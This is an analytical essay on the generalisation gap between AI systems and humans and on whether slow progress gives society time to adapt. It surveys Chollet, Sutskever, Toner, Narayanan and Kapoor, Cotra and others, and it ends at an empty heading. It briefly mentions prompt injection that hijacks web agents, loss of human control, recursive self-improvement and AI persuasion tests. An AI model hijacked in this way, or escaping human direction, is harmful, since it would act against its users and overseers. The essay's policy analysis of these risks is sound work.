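# The generalisation gap between AI and humans, and whether it will close slowly enough for society to adapt

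## What the generalisation gap is and what has to keep pace with it

The generalisation gap is how much worse artificial intelligence (AI) systems are than people at handling unfamiliar situations. A system may answer physics questions as well as an expert but fail at an office task because some detail differs from anything in its training. Researchers disagree about how large the gap is, what causes it and how fast it is shrinking. This disagreement matters because some writers think the gap gives society time to adapt. They argue that while AI systems remain unreliable in unfamiliar situations, researchers can study them, firms can learn to use them and legislatures can write rules. Others expect the gap to close too abruptly for that, or expect AI systems to cause serious harm before it closes.

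### Generalisation and distribution shift

Generalisation means performing well on cases that differ from those in training. Suppose a developer trains a program to recognise cows from thousands of photographs, nearly all taken in pastures. The program does well on new pasture photographs but misses a cow on a beach, because in training the green background predicted the right answer almost as well as the animal did. A child who knows cows only from picture books would probably recognise the one on the beach. The psychologists Thalmann and Schulz (2025) use the green background as an example of how a neural network can succeed for reasons quite unlike a person's. The change from pasture to beach is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use.

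Machine-learning textbooks use "generalisation gap" more narrowly, to mean the difference between a model's error on its training examples and its error on fresh examples of the same kind. The cow program has hardly any gap by that measure, because it starts to fail only when the kind of example changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that robustness and distribution shift raise questions in deep-learning theory that go beyond the classical account of generalisation.

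### Four shortfalls under one name

The comparison with people covers at least four abilities, one of which is learning from few examples. A child can usually recognise an okapi at the zoo after seeing a single picture of one, whereas a conventional image classifier needs many labelled pictures.

Robustness means maintaining performance when inputs, tools or surroundings change. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a school arithmetic problem about a boy who picks kiwis over three days, with an added remark that five of the kiwis were a bit smaller than average, which does not affect the count. Researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse on problems altered in this way than on the originals. They published in 2025, so the result illustrates the weakness but does not measure how large it is now.

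Transfer to new kinds of problem is harder, because the task itself is new. Someone who has run a restaurant kitchen has habits that are useful for organising a field hospital, although few of the steps are the same.

Open-world competence means doing long, loosely specified tasks in real settings that nobody has simplified for the machine. Small errors add up over long tasks. If a job has 100 steps and a system gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes without an error in only about 37% of attempts. People often do better than this arithmetic suggests because they notice and correct their mistakes. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes this advantage to metacognition, the monitoring of one's own performance, which lets people recover even where a machine is better at the individual steps.

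These abilities need not improve together, because developers improve them by different means. Adding altered word problems to the training data can make a model more robust on word problems without reducing how much data it needs. Software that checks a model's work and lets it retry can lengthen the jobs it completes without changing the model. Learning from few examples may require a better learning method, which more data and computers do not automatically provide. The order of improvement matters a good deal for society, because a system can become dangerous while it is still a very inefficient learner. For example, a system that needed a million practice runs to learn how to break into computer networks would be dangerous once someone had paid for those runs.

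### Skill, and the efficiency of acquiring it

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) is an influential attempt to separate what a system can do from how well it learns. François Chollet, then at Google, defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. He argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence on its own, because a developer with unlimited training data, or unlimited freedom to build in prior knowledge, can produce any level of skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used general abilities to learn it, whereas a chess program may owe its strength to its programmers.

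The formal version of the definition uses algorithmic information theory, a mathematical treatment of how much information it takes to describe something. Without its weights and averages, it reduces roughly to a ratio:

intelligence ≈ generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty measures how far the tasks go beyond what the system has already met. Priors are the knowledge it starts with, and experience is the information it takes in while learning. Chollet averages over a stated range of tasks, so the result applies only to that range. Two systems with the same test score can differ widely in intelligence if one needed far more data to reach that score.

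Chollet also ranks generalisation by its reach. Local generalisation covers new examples of a familiar kind, such as new photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalisation covers unforeseen situations within one wide activity, such as driving, or walking into an unfamiliar kitchen and making a cup of coffee. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and in 2019 Chollet attributed it only to humans and possibly other intelligent species. He also asks whether a situation is new to the developer as well as to the system. A developer who knows the test in advance can prepare the system for it, and the score then partly reflects the developer's foresight.

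### How people generalise, and where they fail

The gap is measured against people, so the limits of human generalisation matter. In the experiments that Thalmann and Schulz reviewed, people rely on simple rules, similarity to remembered examples, and abstract rules. A person sorting faces into families may begin with a rule such as "small noses belong to family A" and, with practice, shift towards comparing each new face with faces already seen. Abstract rules carry over to quite different material. For example, seven-month-old infants recognise an ABA pattern in syllables they have not heard before. In another experiment, participants practised two reward patterns separately, one rising in a straight line and one repeating in cycles. They then handled the sum of the two very accurately on the first trial.

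The preference for simple rules also leads people into error. In one study, humans and rats learned equally well to sort items into categories that no simple rule could capture, but on new items the rats performed as well as before and the humans did substantially worse. People approximate curves with straight lines, and when the feature that matters in a task changes, they struggle to stop relying on the old one. *Object Bias Disrupts Rule-Based Generalization in Adults Across Domains* reports from two experiments that surface resemblance can also interfere when adults generalise a simple sequence rule they have learned. Practice often has narrow effects. For example, training on a working-memory task produces large gains on that task and none on very similar ones.

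Thalmann and Schulz conclude that AI systems generalise using the same mechanisms as people, often with better results and sometimes with worse. They attribute human success to efficient mental representations, which people can draw from a lifetime of experience, and they want comparisons to use tasks new to both people and AI. On this evidence, machines are worse than people at some kinds of generalisation and better at others, so sweeping claims that they generalise worse need care.

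### Sutskever's claim

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads Safe Superintelligence, made such a statement in November 2025. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was trying to explain why models did so well on hard evaluations while their economic impact lagged far behind. His example was a model that fixes a bug but introduces a second one, then brings back the first when the user complains about the second.

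Part of Sutskever's explanation is how companies train models. In pre-training, developers feed a model nearly all the text they can get, so they hardly need to choose what to include. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training adjusts its behaviour according to the score for each attempt. Developers have to choose these tasks, and Sutskever suspects that they take inspiration from the evaluations because they want good results on release day. The model becomes strong on tasks that resemble the evaluations, but if it generalises poorly, it improves much less on other tasks.

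Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every problem and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever said today's models are like the first student, but even more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

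Another possible explanation for the human advantage is evolution. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, but with a visual system that millions of years of selection may have prepared. Sutskever accepts this explanation for vision and movement, but he thinks it fails for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have shaped. He infers that people have a better way of learning.

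Sutskever offered no measurements, and what he said about other companies' training was partly hearsay. His own firm is also betting that new research matters more than further scale. The analogy is weak in one respect, because the over-practised student is human, and the working-memory studies suggest that the gains people make from heavy practice are often narrow. Still, the mechanism he describes is a version of the one Chollet warned about, and it gives good reason to suspect that rising evaluation scores overstate how far the gap has closed. Sutskever does not regard the gap as permanent, because he takes human learning as proof that a better method exists, but he declined to say in detail what he thinks that method is.

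### Jaggedness

Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. A jagged system performs well on some tasks and poorly on others that seem equally hard, or easier, to people. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, recalls in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing) that he and his co-authors coined "jagged frontier" in 2023. According to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count objects in an image or recover from basic errors in longer tasks.

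*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to measure jaggedness against a human baseline. Since people are uneven too, a model whose strengths and weaknesses match those of the human population counts as smooth. For each task, the method subtracts the human average from the model's score and divides by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. It caps the result, for instance at 3 in either direction, so that one extreme score cannot outweigh the rest. These values form the model's jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is its jaggedness index. An index of 0 means that the model is equally far above the human average, or equally far below it, on every task.

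Their worked example uses AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, the visual puzzles that Chollet published with his definition.

| Model | Mathematics, in standard deviations from the human average | Visual puzzles, in the same units | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

Within one model generation, the puzzle result rose by about 1.5 standard deviations and the mathematics result by 0.3, so a weak area improved much faster than a strong one. But two tasks are very little evidence. The mathematics test has only 15 questions, and a perfect score would come to 2.5 standard deviations, which left the newer model little room to pull further ahead.

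A broader set of measurements looks more uneven. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight groups of abilities for several systems. Language, semantic memory and social cognition were among the strongest, and action planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence were among the weakest. The systems differed in overall level, but their abilities ranked in largely the same order, as one would expect if models stay uneven while they improve.

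Nobody has a settled explanation for jaggedness. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) observes that, in a large system, researchers rarely know which intermediate quantities a task requires or whether the system computes them. That makes it hard to predict how long jaggedness will last. Morris and colleagues think it will probably endure, but allow that a sufficiently advanced system might learn to repair its own deficits. The policy researcher Helen Toner also expects it to continue, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*.

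### Two durations

The time available to adapt to a capability runs from clear warning of it to its wide or dangerous use. The gap closes slowly enough if safety researchers, organisations and lawmakers can respond within that time.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the warning period before criminals or terrorists can misuse a dangerous capability, which runs from when the capability is clearly forecast to when it is widely available. The buffer exists because the first developer to reach a capability pays heavily for it, after which the cost of reproducing it drops. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. A handful of rival developers can often match a leading system within months, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication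 on law and security.

If a clear forecast comes two years before a capability spreads, a defence that takes three years to build will arrive a year late. Delaying the spread by a year would make up the difference, as would forecasting the capability a year earlier. Toner favours both kinds of effort. Whether society can adapt in time therefore depends on how much warning it gets as well as on how fast the gap closes. If an ability improves gradually for five years but nobody measures it until the last six months, society has only those six months to prepare.

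Warnings are seldom as clear as this example assumes, so policymakers spend some of the response time deciding whether a warning is real. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Morris and colleagues suggest that tracking which abilities are growing fastest would help. For example, a sudden jump in the automated discovery of software flaws could endanger power grids or banks before defences mature.

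How slowly the gap must close depends on the risk, because each risk calls for a different response. In cybersecurity, developers must write and distribute patches, and administrators must install them while keeping services running. AI has so far helped much more with finding flaws than with making patches, according to a Lawfare article on managed access, the practice of giving defenders a new model first. For biological weapons, the defences Toner lists include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. Much of this requires laboratories, factories and public money, and would plausibly take years.

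AI's effects on jobs follow yet another timetable. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* treats labour markets and misuse separately. Effects on employment depend on diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and institutions, which takes time because companies must build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation. Attackers face few of those delays, so the paper's argument about misuse relies on building up defences across society.

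Toner does not extend the adaptation buffer to loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction. She argues that people have long experience of new tools in the wrong hands but have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves. The danger could also come from the most advanced system while only its developer has it, in which case the months or years before rivals catch up would give no protection.

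## The argument that slow progress gives society time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made an influential case that society will have time to adapt. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy too, but over decades. They also think people can keep control of AI during that time without drastic government action or a technical breakthrough. The essay does not cover military AI.

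### From a new method to its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four processes that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which can require new habits, new ways of organising firms and new laws. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, use programming as an example. The language model is the method, an AI code editor is the product, and early adopters use the editor to make simple apps.

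The essay's historical example is electrification. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed it did not become much more efficient until they redesigned whole factories around the production line, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and changing how they hired and trained people. Firms had to work this out by experiment, and a better dynamo would not have saved them much time.

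Other delays come earlier, while developers are still trying to make a product dependable. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, could learn chess in hours by playing against itself because losing a game did no harm. Driverless cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because developers could expand road testing only as far as safety allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor call the result a capability-reliability gap, the difference between what a system can do at least sometimes and what it does dependably. They see the same gap in agents, AI systems that take actions for a user. Booking the wrong flight is much less serious than crashing a car, but it is still too costly a mistake for companies to let an agent learn by making it thousands of times.

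Much of what an agent would need to learn is also tacit knowledge, which people in an organisation have but have never written down, so a model cannot pick it up by reading. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect developers to repeat the learning process in each sector, and sometimes in each organisation. Privacy rules and commercial secrecy limit how much one firm's experience can help another.

Where mistakes can injure people, institutions slow the adoption of AI further. The essay gives the example of a tool from the hospital software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. This predicted sepsis well in old records because it showed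 that a doctor already suspected the illness, but it didn't help with patients who hadn't been diagnosed yet, for whom a warning would be useful.

Testers can easily miss an error like this in a complex model, so cautious institutions prefer simpler models. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning in decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal risk or child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Regulators reinforce this caution, as the US Food and Drug Administration does when it supervises medical devices. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow diffusion to remain the norm wherever errors have serious consequences.

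### Would the argument survive very fast progress?

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would apply however fast AI methods improved. In their view, both benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, so a better model in a laboratory changes little by itself. They expanded on this in September 2025 in a guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Interest in the essay had surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor warned new sympathisers that they might have misunderstood the thesis. It does not predict that capabilities will stall, so it is neither supported by a weak release nor refuted by a breakthrough.

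That claim is more convincing for institutional delays than for delays in learning. Passing a law, reorganising a company or running a drug trial takes time however good the model is. But the learning process is slow largely because current systems need so much practice in the setting where they will work. A system that could learn a new job from a few weeks of instruction, as many people can, would make far fewer serious mistakes. It could also pick up tacit knowledge by asking colleagues. The argument from slow learning therefore depends on the generalisation gap staying open.

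### Why uneven ability may last

Toner gives several reasons to expect the gap to stay open in places. One is that reinforcement learning works best where developers can score the results. A computer can check a program or a mathematical answer, and models have improved very quickly at programming and mathematics. But it may take years to find out whether a business strategy was good. Toner also gives the everyday example of planning a child's summer camps. This doesn't take great intellect, but parents have to weigh dates, reviews and where the child's friends are going, which are hard to turn into a score.

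A model also needs information about its situation in a form it can read. A software project is ideal because it already consists of text. Toner contrasts this with the job of a colleague who manages the finances of their research centre at Georgetown University. The colleague works through several clumsy web portals and guidance documents, some of them out of date. She also has to know whom to ask for exceptions and stay on good terms with them. Toner thinks a model built to do this job would probably have to be rebuilt for the next university.

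Some settings are also hostile. Nobody is trying to trick a model that helps a team of scientists, but an agent on the open web may come across a page with hidden instructions meant to hijack it, an attack called prompt injection. Military users face opponents with a strong incentive to make their systems fail.

Toner's last reason is physical work, which matters even in some jobs that look purely mental. Her husband is a chemist who builds parts for his experiments, finds out why they don't work and builds new ones. An experienced colleague could advise him over a video call, but Toner doubts that an AI system with no hands-on experience could give equally good advice.

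She thinks AI is probably improving on many of these obstacles, and she does not claim that any of them is permanent. She also warns against inferring that the transition will be calm. AI with uneven abilities could still cause severe disruption in the short run, and could eventually surpass people at most things. She compares the transition to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box, where the final temperature is easy to predict but the swirls along the way are far more complicated.

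The order in which AI gains abilities matters a great deal for society. If AI becomes good at attacking computer networks before it becomes good at defending them, defenders cannot count on later models to restore the balance in time. Toner therefore wants people to start working on defensive uses of AI now, so that defence is among AI's strengths.

### Time to prepare for misuse

Slow diffusion offers little protection against criminals, so the time to prepare for misuse has to come from Toner's adaptation buffer.

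Toner bases the idea on two opposite cost trends. Training the most advanced models keeps getting more expensive, so a government can track the leading developers by watching a small number of huge computing clusters. But any given level of ability gets cheaper over time, so a growing number of people could build or run, for example, a model that can help a novice attack a power grid. Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She concludes that controls on access can delay the spread of a dangerous ability but cannot prevent it indefinitely.

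A delay is still useful if people prepare during it. Companies lengthen this buffer when they keep their newest models private for months or years before anyone releases a downloadable equivalent. Better forecasting also lengthens it. Toner praises uplift trials, in which researchers measure how much a model helps people with a task such as making a biological weapon. When she wrote, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. Her evidence included OpenAI's statement that its Deep Research tool was close to giving such help.

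Toner also describes how the buffer could turn out too short. Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving hardly any warning. Operators of critical infrastructure might find it extremely hard to overhaul their security. Several new threats might arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and international crises, and in that case she is pessimistic about society's chances.

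Narayanan and Kapoor think the buffer is already short. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say publicly available models lag the most advanced ones by a few months at most. They conclude that governments should focus mostly on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's precedent is automated tools for finding software flaws, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks it. These tools have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders have gained more from them than attackers have, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that internet security first went through a period when 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. They also think schools, hospitals and power grids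 are at real risk now, and they doubt that the US government is good at the coordination that resilience requires. Their precedent gives grounds for expecting defenders to catch up eventually, but it doesn't show that they can do so within a few months.

### Cotra's question about transfer

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Narayanan published by the magazine *Asterisk* in April 2025, Ajeya Cotra challenged the claim that AI has to learn each job on the job. Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked what would happen if training in games, code and simulations, where AI can practise easily, carried over to work where practice is harder to get. As an illustration, she suggested that ten million attempts at video games might reduce the real-world examples a system needs to learn a lawyer's job from ten million to ten thousand.

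Narayanan agreed that this would count heavily against his position. He added that the consequences of errors matter as well as the cost of data. In his experience, tools that research a question and write a report were more useful than agents that shop online, since a report does not commit the user to anything.

Cotra and Narayanan also disagreed about why AI systems are unreliable. Cotra suspects that current systems lack just one or two general abilities, such as noticing their own mistakes and learning from little data. If those reached human level, reliability could improve in many areas at once, whereas many people imagine that developers must remove errors one by one, with huge amounts of data for each task. Narayanan replied that he thinks a long process is most likely, though not logically required.

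He gave specific examples of what would change his mind. He would be impressed by any real-world skill that a system had learned mostly in the laboratory, such as planning a wedding or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. An agent reliable enough to go shopping would persuade him even if it were too slow and expensive to sell, because he does not expect cost to remain a barrier for long. A general personal assistant that worked well without special preparation in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his assessment, as would evidence that AI companies were letting their own systems lead teams and move large sums of money.

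Cotra also objected that AI may take decades to reach the most cautious hospital or law firm, but one reckless or malicious user could cause a catastrophe before then. She also worries that companies will use AI mainly to speed up their own research, so that the public sees little until a very capable system arrives. Narayanan considers this unlikely because he thinks much of the learning has to happen through deployment.

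When she asked why he expected enough warning, he said he thinks progress is continuous by default and that researchers can make it more so by measuring the right things. He added that without continuity, policymakers would have to take burdensome precautions against something they could not observe. That last reason explains why continuity would be convenient, but it is not evidence that progress will be continuous. His case for warning therefore depends on good measurement, and both he and Cotra want companies to disclose more about how they use AI internally.

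### How fast would capable AI spread?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, disputes the part of the argument about institutions. In reply to the essay, it argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, whereas the boldest ones will determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital needs meetings, a contract, IT specialists and staff training when it buys a sepsis tool, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can simply open a chatbot. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and suggests that general-purpose AI spreads easily because people can consult it much like an assistant.

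The group cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. Few of the usual barriers apply inside an AI company, where staff are skilled users and face little regulation. The group expects AI to speed up AI research there until systems become capable enough to overcome many of the remaining obstacles. It also rejects the idea that driverless cars show a fixed limit on how fast AI can progress. Teenagers learn to drive quickly, so the two decades spent developing driverless cars may only show how inefficiently current systems learn.

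The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a related criticism in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, although he expects human-level AI to take another decade or two. He calls talk of slow diffusion an excuse for missing capabilities, and argues that firms make limited use of AI because it cannot yet do most of their work. If he is right, today's slow adoption is weak evidence of how quickly firms would adopt a system that could do that work, because a company can benefit from a capable new employee without redesigning itself.

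Narayanan and Kapoor had answered some of this in their September 2025 guide on AI as Normal Technology. They argue that people confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of users a new feature overnight, but diffusion depends on how much they use it and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. The guide also cites a survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but many of the uses were mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier.

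The two sides are partly counting different things, since a doctor who consulted a chatbot once and one who does so hourly both count as users. The guide's figures are good evidence that access alone did not transform medical work in 2024. They are not evidence against the point about AI companies and armed forces, where a few heavy users could matter more than millions of occasional ones. Narayanan and Kapoor reply to the point about AI companies that a system cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. They do not reply to the point about armed forces because their essay excludes military AI.

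In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (June 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor use software engineering as a test case because AI is especially capable in it, adoption has been very fast and regulation is light. They divide the work into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it. AI greatly reduces the work of building, but they argue that better capabilities alone will not do the same for deciding and delivering. They therefore reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it crosses some threshold of ability.

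Software engineering is a fair test, because a profession with so little protection should be among the first that AI replaces. The evidence shows that AI's great skill at coding has not been enough to replace software engineers. It cannot show whether engineers will still be needed for deciding and delivering once AI is good at those too, so the "won't" in the title goes further than the evidence so far. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI is getting better at the middle layer. In May 2026, in an otherwise critical review of Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system, they and their colleagues reported mounting evidence of agents working on certain kinds of task for very long periods with little or no human help (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026).

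The most significant development is that the thesis has become weaker. In the 2025 guide they said it held even if AI began to improve its own capabilities, although they admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". In his summary on AI as Normal Technology, he names recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as a possible cause of one. He said in the talk that he was not losing sleep over this. Even so, the thesis now holds only until a discontinuity, rather than at any speed of progress, and his dispute with his critics is about whether a discontinuity is coming.

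### Two predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions in the 2025 essay. They predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They reasoned that chance limits how well anyone can do at these tasks, and that skilled people are already close to that limit. The predictions matter for safety because they think AI will be much easier to control if it cannot far outperform people assisted by AI.

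The AI Futures Project accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to place them at the current human level. Someone writing in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were as good as forecasters could get. Researchers later identified "superforecasters", individuals with much better records, and then found ways to combine many people's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their guide that they had never meant that the human level was fixed, since people improve with better data and tools, including AI. They meant that having the most computation does not give a decisive advantage in forecasting, as it does in chess.

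This clarification makes the forecasting prediction harder to test. If the human team may use the latest AI, it can adopt the AI's forecast and will rarely lose by much. A fair test would limit the humans to the simple tools in the original wording. It would also need trained opponents rather than average entrants, enough geopolitical questions to rule out luck, and a clear margin of victory. An AI win in a public tournament on a site such as Metaculus would count against the prediction only to the extent that the tournament met those conditions.

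To test the persuasion prediction, researchers would have to ask people to do something they have good reason to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the difficulty with an earlier study, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. In some of its tests, participants had nothing to lose, because the researchers only asked whether they believed a claim after talking to the AI. Others involved a small cost, such as giving up a £20 bonus to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people often donate voluntarily, so these tests do not necessarily show whether AI could talk someone into a dangerous act.

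Their standard is reasonable but hard to meet, since researchers cannot ethically talk people into seriously harming themselves. Experiments will probably have to test whether people can be persuaded to make small sacrifices instead. If AI clearly outdid trained fundraisers in such an experiment, the prediction as worded would still be consistent with the result. But the reasoning behind it would look weaker, because the result would show that skilled people are not close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve.

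## The argument that the gap can close abruptly

Narayanan's case now makes an exception for a discontinuity, which could happen in four main ways. Small, steady gains in accuracy can quickly make long tasks feasible. Developers can fix the one weakness that was preventing AI from doing a whole job. A new training method, or new software around a model, can improve many abilities at once. And AI systems can speed up the research that produces their successors. The strength of the evidence for these mechanisms varies a good deal, and so does the amount of warning people would have.

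### Steady improvement, sudden usefulness

Suppose a task has n steps and a system gets each one right with probability p. If every step must go right, and errors on different steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is:

success = pⁿ

The system completes tasks of length n half the time when pⁿ = 0.5. Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p).

| Success on each step | Success on a 70-step task | Length completed half the time |
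|---|---|---|
| 94% | 1% | 11 steps |
| 97% | 12% | 23 steps |
| 99% | 49% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 93% | 693 steps |

Between the first row and the third, per-step accuracy rises by only five percentage points, but the system goes from almost never finishing the 70-step task to finishing it about half the time. When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the system can complete. Steady progress on single steps can therefore look abrupt to someone who only measures whole tasks.

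The model makes the strong assumptions that all steps are equally hard and that a system can't recover from mistakes. If a system notices and repairs 90% of its errors, a 1% error rate falls to 0.1%, and success on the 70-step task rises from 49% to 93%, even though the system is no better at getting a step right first time. Errors may also cluster, for example when a system misreads its instructions and then gets every later step wrong. A real job also combines tasks that become feasible at different times, so average success across the job rises more gradually than success on any one task.

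In its Economic Index report, Anthropic found that Claude's success rate in real use is lower on tasks that would take a person longer. The constant-error model predicts this, but so would almost any theory in which longer tasks are harder.

The model also gives the best reason not to read too much into it. On a long task of any length, a system has to cut its error rate to roughly a seventh to go from 1% success to 50%, and then cut the remaining rate to about a seventieth to reach 99%. So a system can quickly become good enough for work that tolerates failure, yet take much longer to become reliable enough for other work.

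How much this slower stage protects society depends on the consequences of failure. Coey (2026) points out in *On Jaggedness* that best-case performance matters most where one success is enough, as in a search for a proof that a computer can easily check, while worst-case performance matters most where a single failure could be catastrophic. A system that completes a task 12% of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 72% of the time. A hospital could not use such a system unsupervised, but an attacker might find it very useful if they could tell when an attempt had worked and lost little when one failed.

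### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same arithmetic explains much of an older dispute. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. On some arithmetic problems, for example, scores stayed close to zero across a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply.

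Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring method. Suppose an answer has five digits and earns credit only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores about 3%, and one that gets each right 90% of the time scores about 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sharp jumps in arithmetic turned into fairly smooth curves. Wei and colleagues had already mentioned this possibility.

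The reply is convincing about prediction, but the jumps still matter. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so the model does become useful rather suddenly. Researchers can see this coming if they measure accuracy on the parts of an answer, but may miss it if they check only whether the finished answer is right. Both sides of the dispute relied on comparisons between models of different sizes. Those models are now several generations old, and developers today also improve models by means other than size.

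### When one weakness holds back a whole job

Real tasks have hard and easy parts, and a single hard part can largely determine whether the whole task succeeds. Coey models this by multiplying the chances of success on each part. Economists call this O-ring production, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Suppose a job has ten parts, and a system succeeds 99% of the time on nine of them but only 10% of the time on the tenth. It completes the job on about 9% of attempts. If developers raise the tenth part to 99%, the completion rate jumps to about 90%, although the average score per part rises only from 90% to 99%.

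Mollick describes this process in One Useful Thing using the term "reverse salient", which comes from the historian Thomas Hughes. Hughes used it for the single technical or social problem that often stalled progress in the growth of electrical systems. Mollick expects AI companies to concentrate on problems like these, and AI to advance in sudden jumps as a result.

His example is slide presentations. AI models could summarise a book well, but they had to make slides by writing code, and the results were rather dull. Google then released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that could produce coherent text within a picture. This allowed Google's NotebookLM to create each slide as a single image, in almost any style. Models had been able to do the intellectual part of the work for more than a year, so better images were enough to make the product much more useful. Some limitations remained;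 for example, users could not edit the slides.

Mollick also describes a case where a small weakness meant people were still needed. Researchers used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine many medical studies to establish what the evidence supports. The work took two days, compared with an estimated 12 work-years by traditional methods. But the system could not open supplementary files or email authors to ask for unpublished data. These problems accounted for less than 1% of the errors, but an expert still had to deal with them. Giving a system access to email doesn't require a research breakthrough, so a bottleneck like this could disappear quickly.

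But removing one bottleneck often reveals another. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic called this an example of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part took. If writing code takes half of a project's time and becomes instantaneous, the project still takes half as long as before. Institutional delays, such as drug trials, would also remain. Mollick observes that every sudden advance so far has still left work for people.

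People also often do the part of a job that AI can't yet do well. If a person does the tenth part of the imaginary job correctly 95% of the time and the AI does the rest, they complete the job on about 87% of attempts. If the AI then learns to do the tenth part correctly 99% of the time, the completion rate rises only to 90%, but the employer suddenly no longer needs the person. Removing a bottleneck could therefore cause a sudden shock to employment, or to human oversight, without much change in the amount or quality of work done.

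### New methods that raise many abilities together

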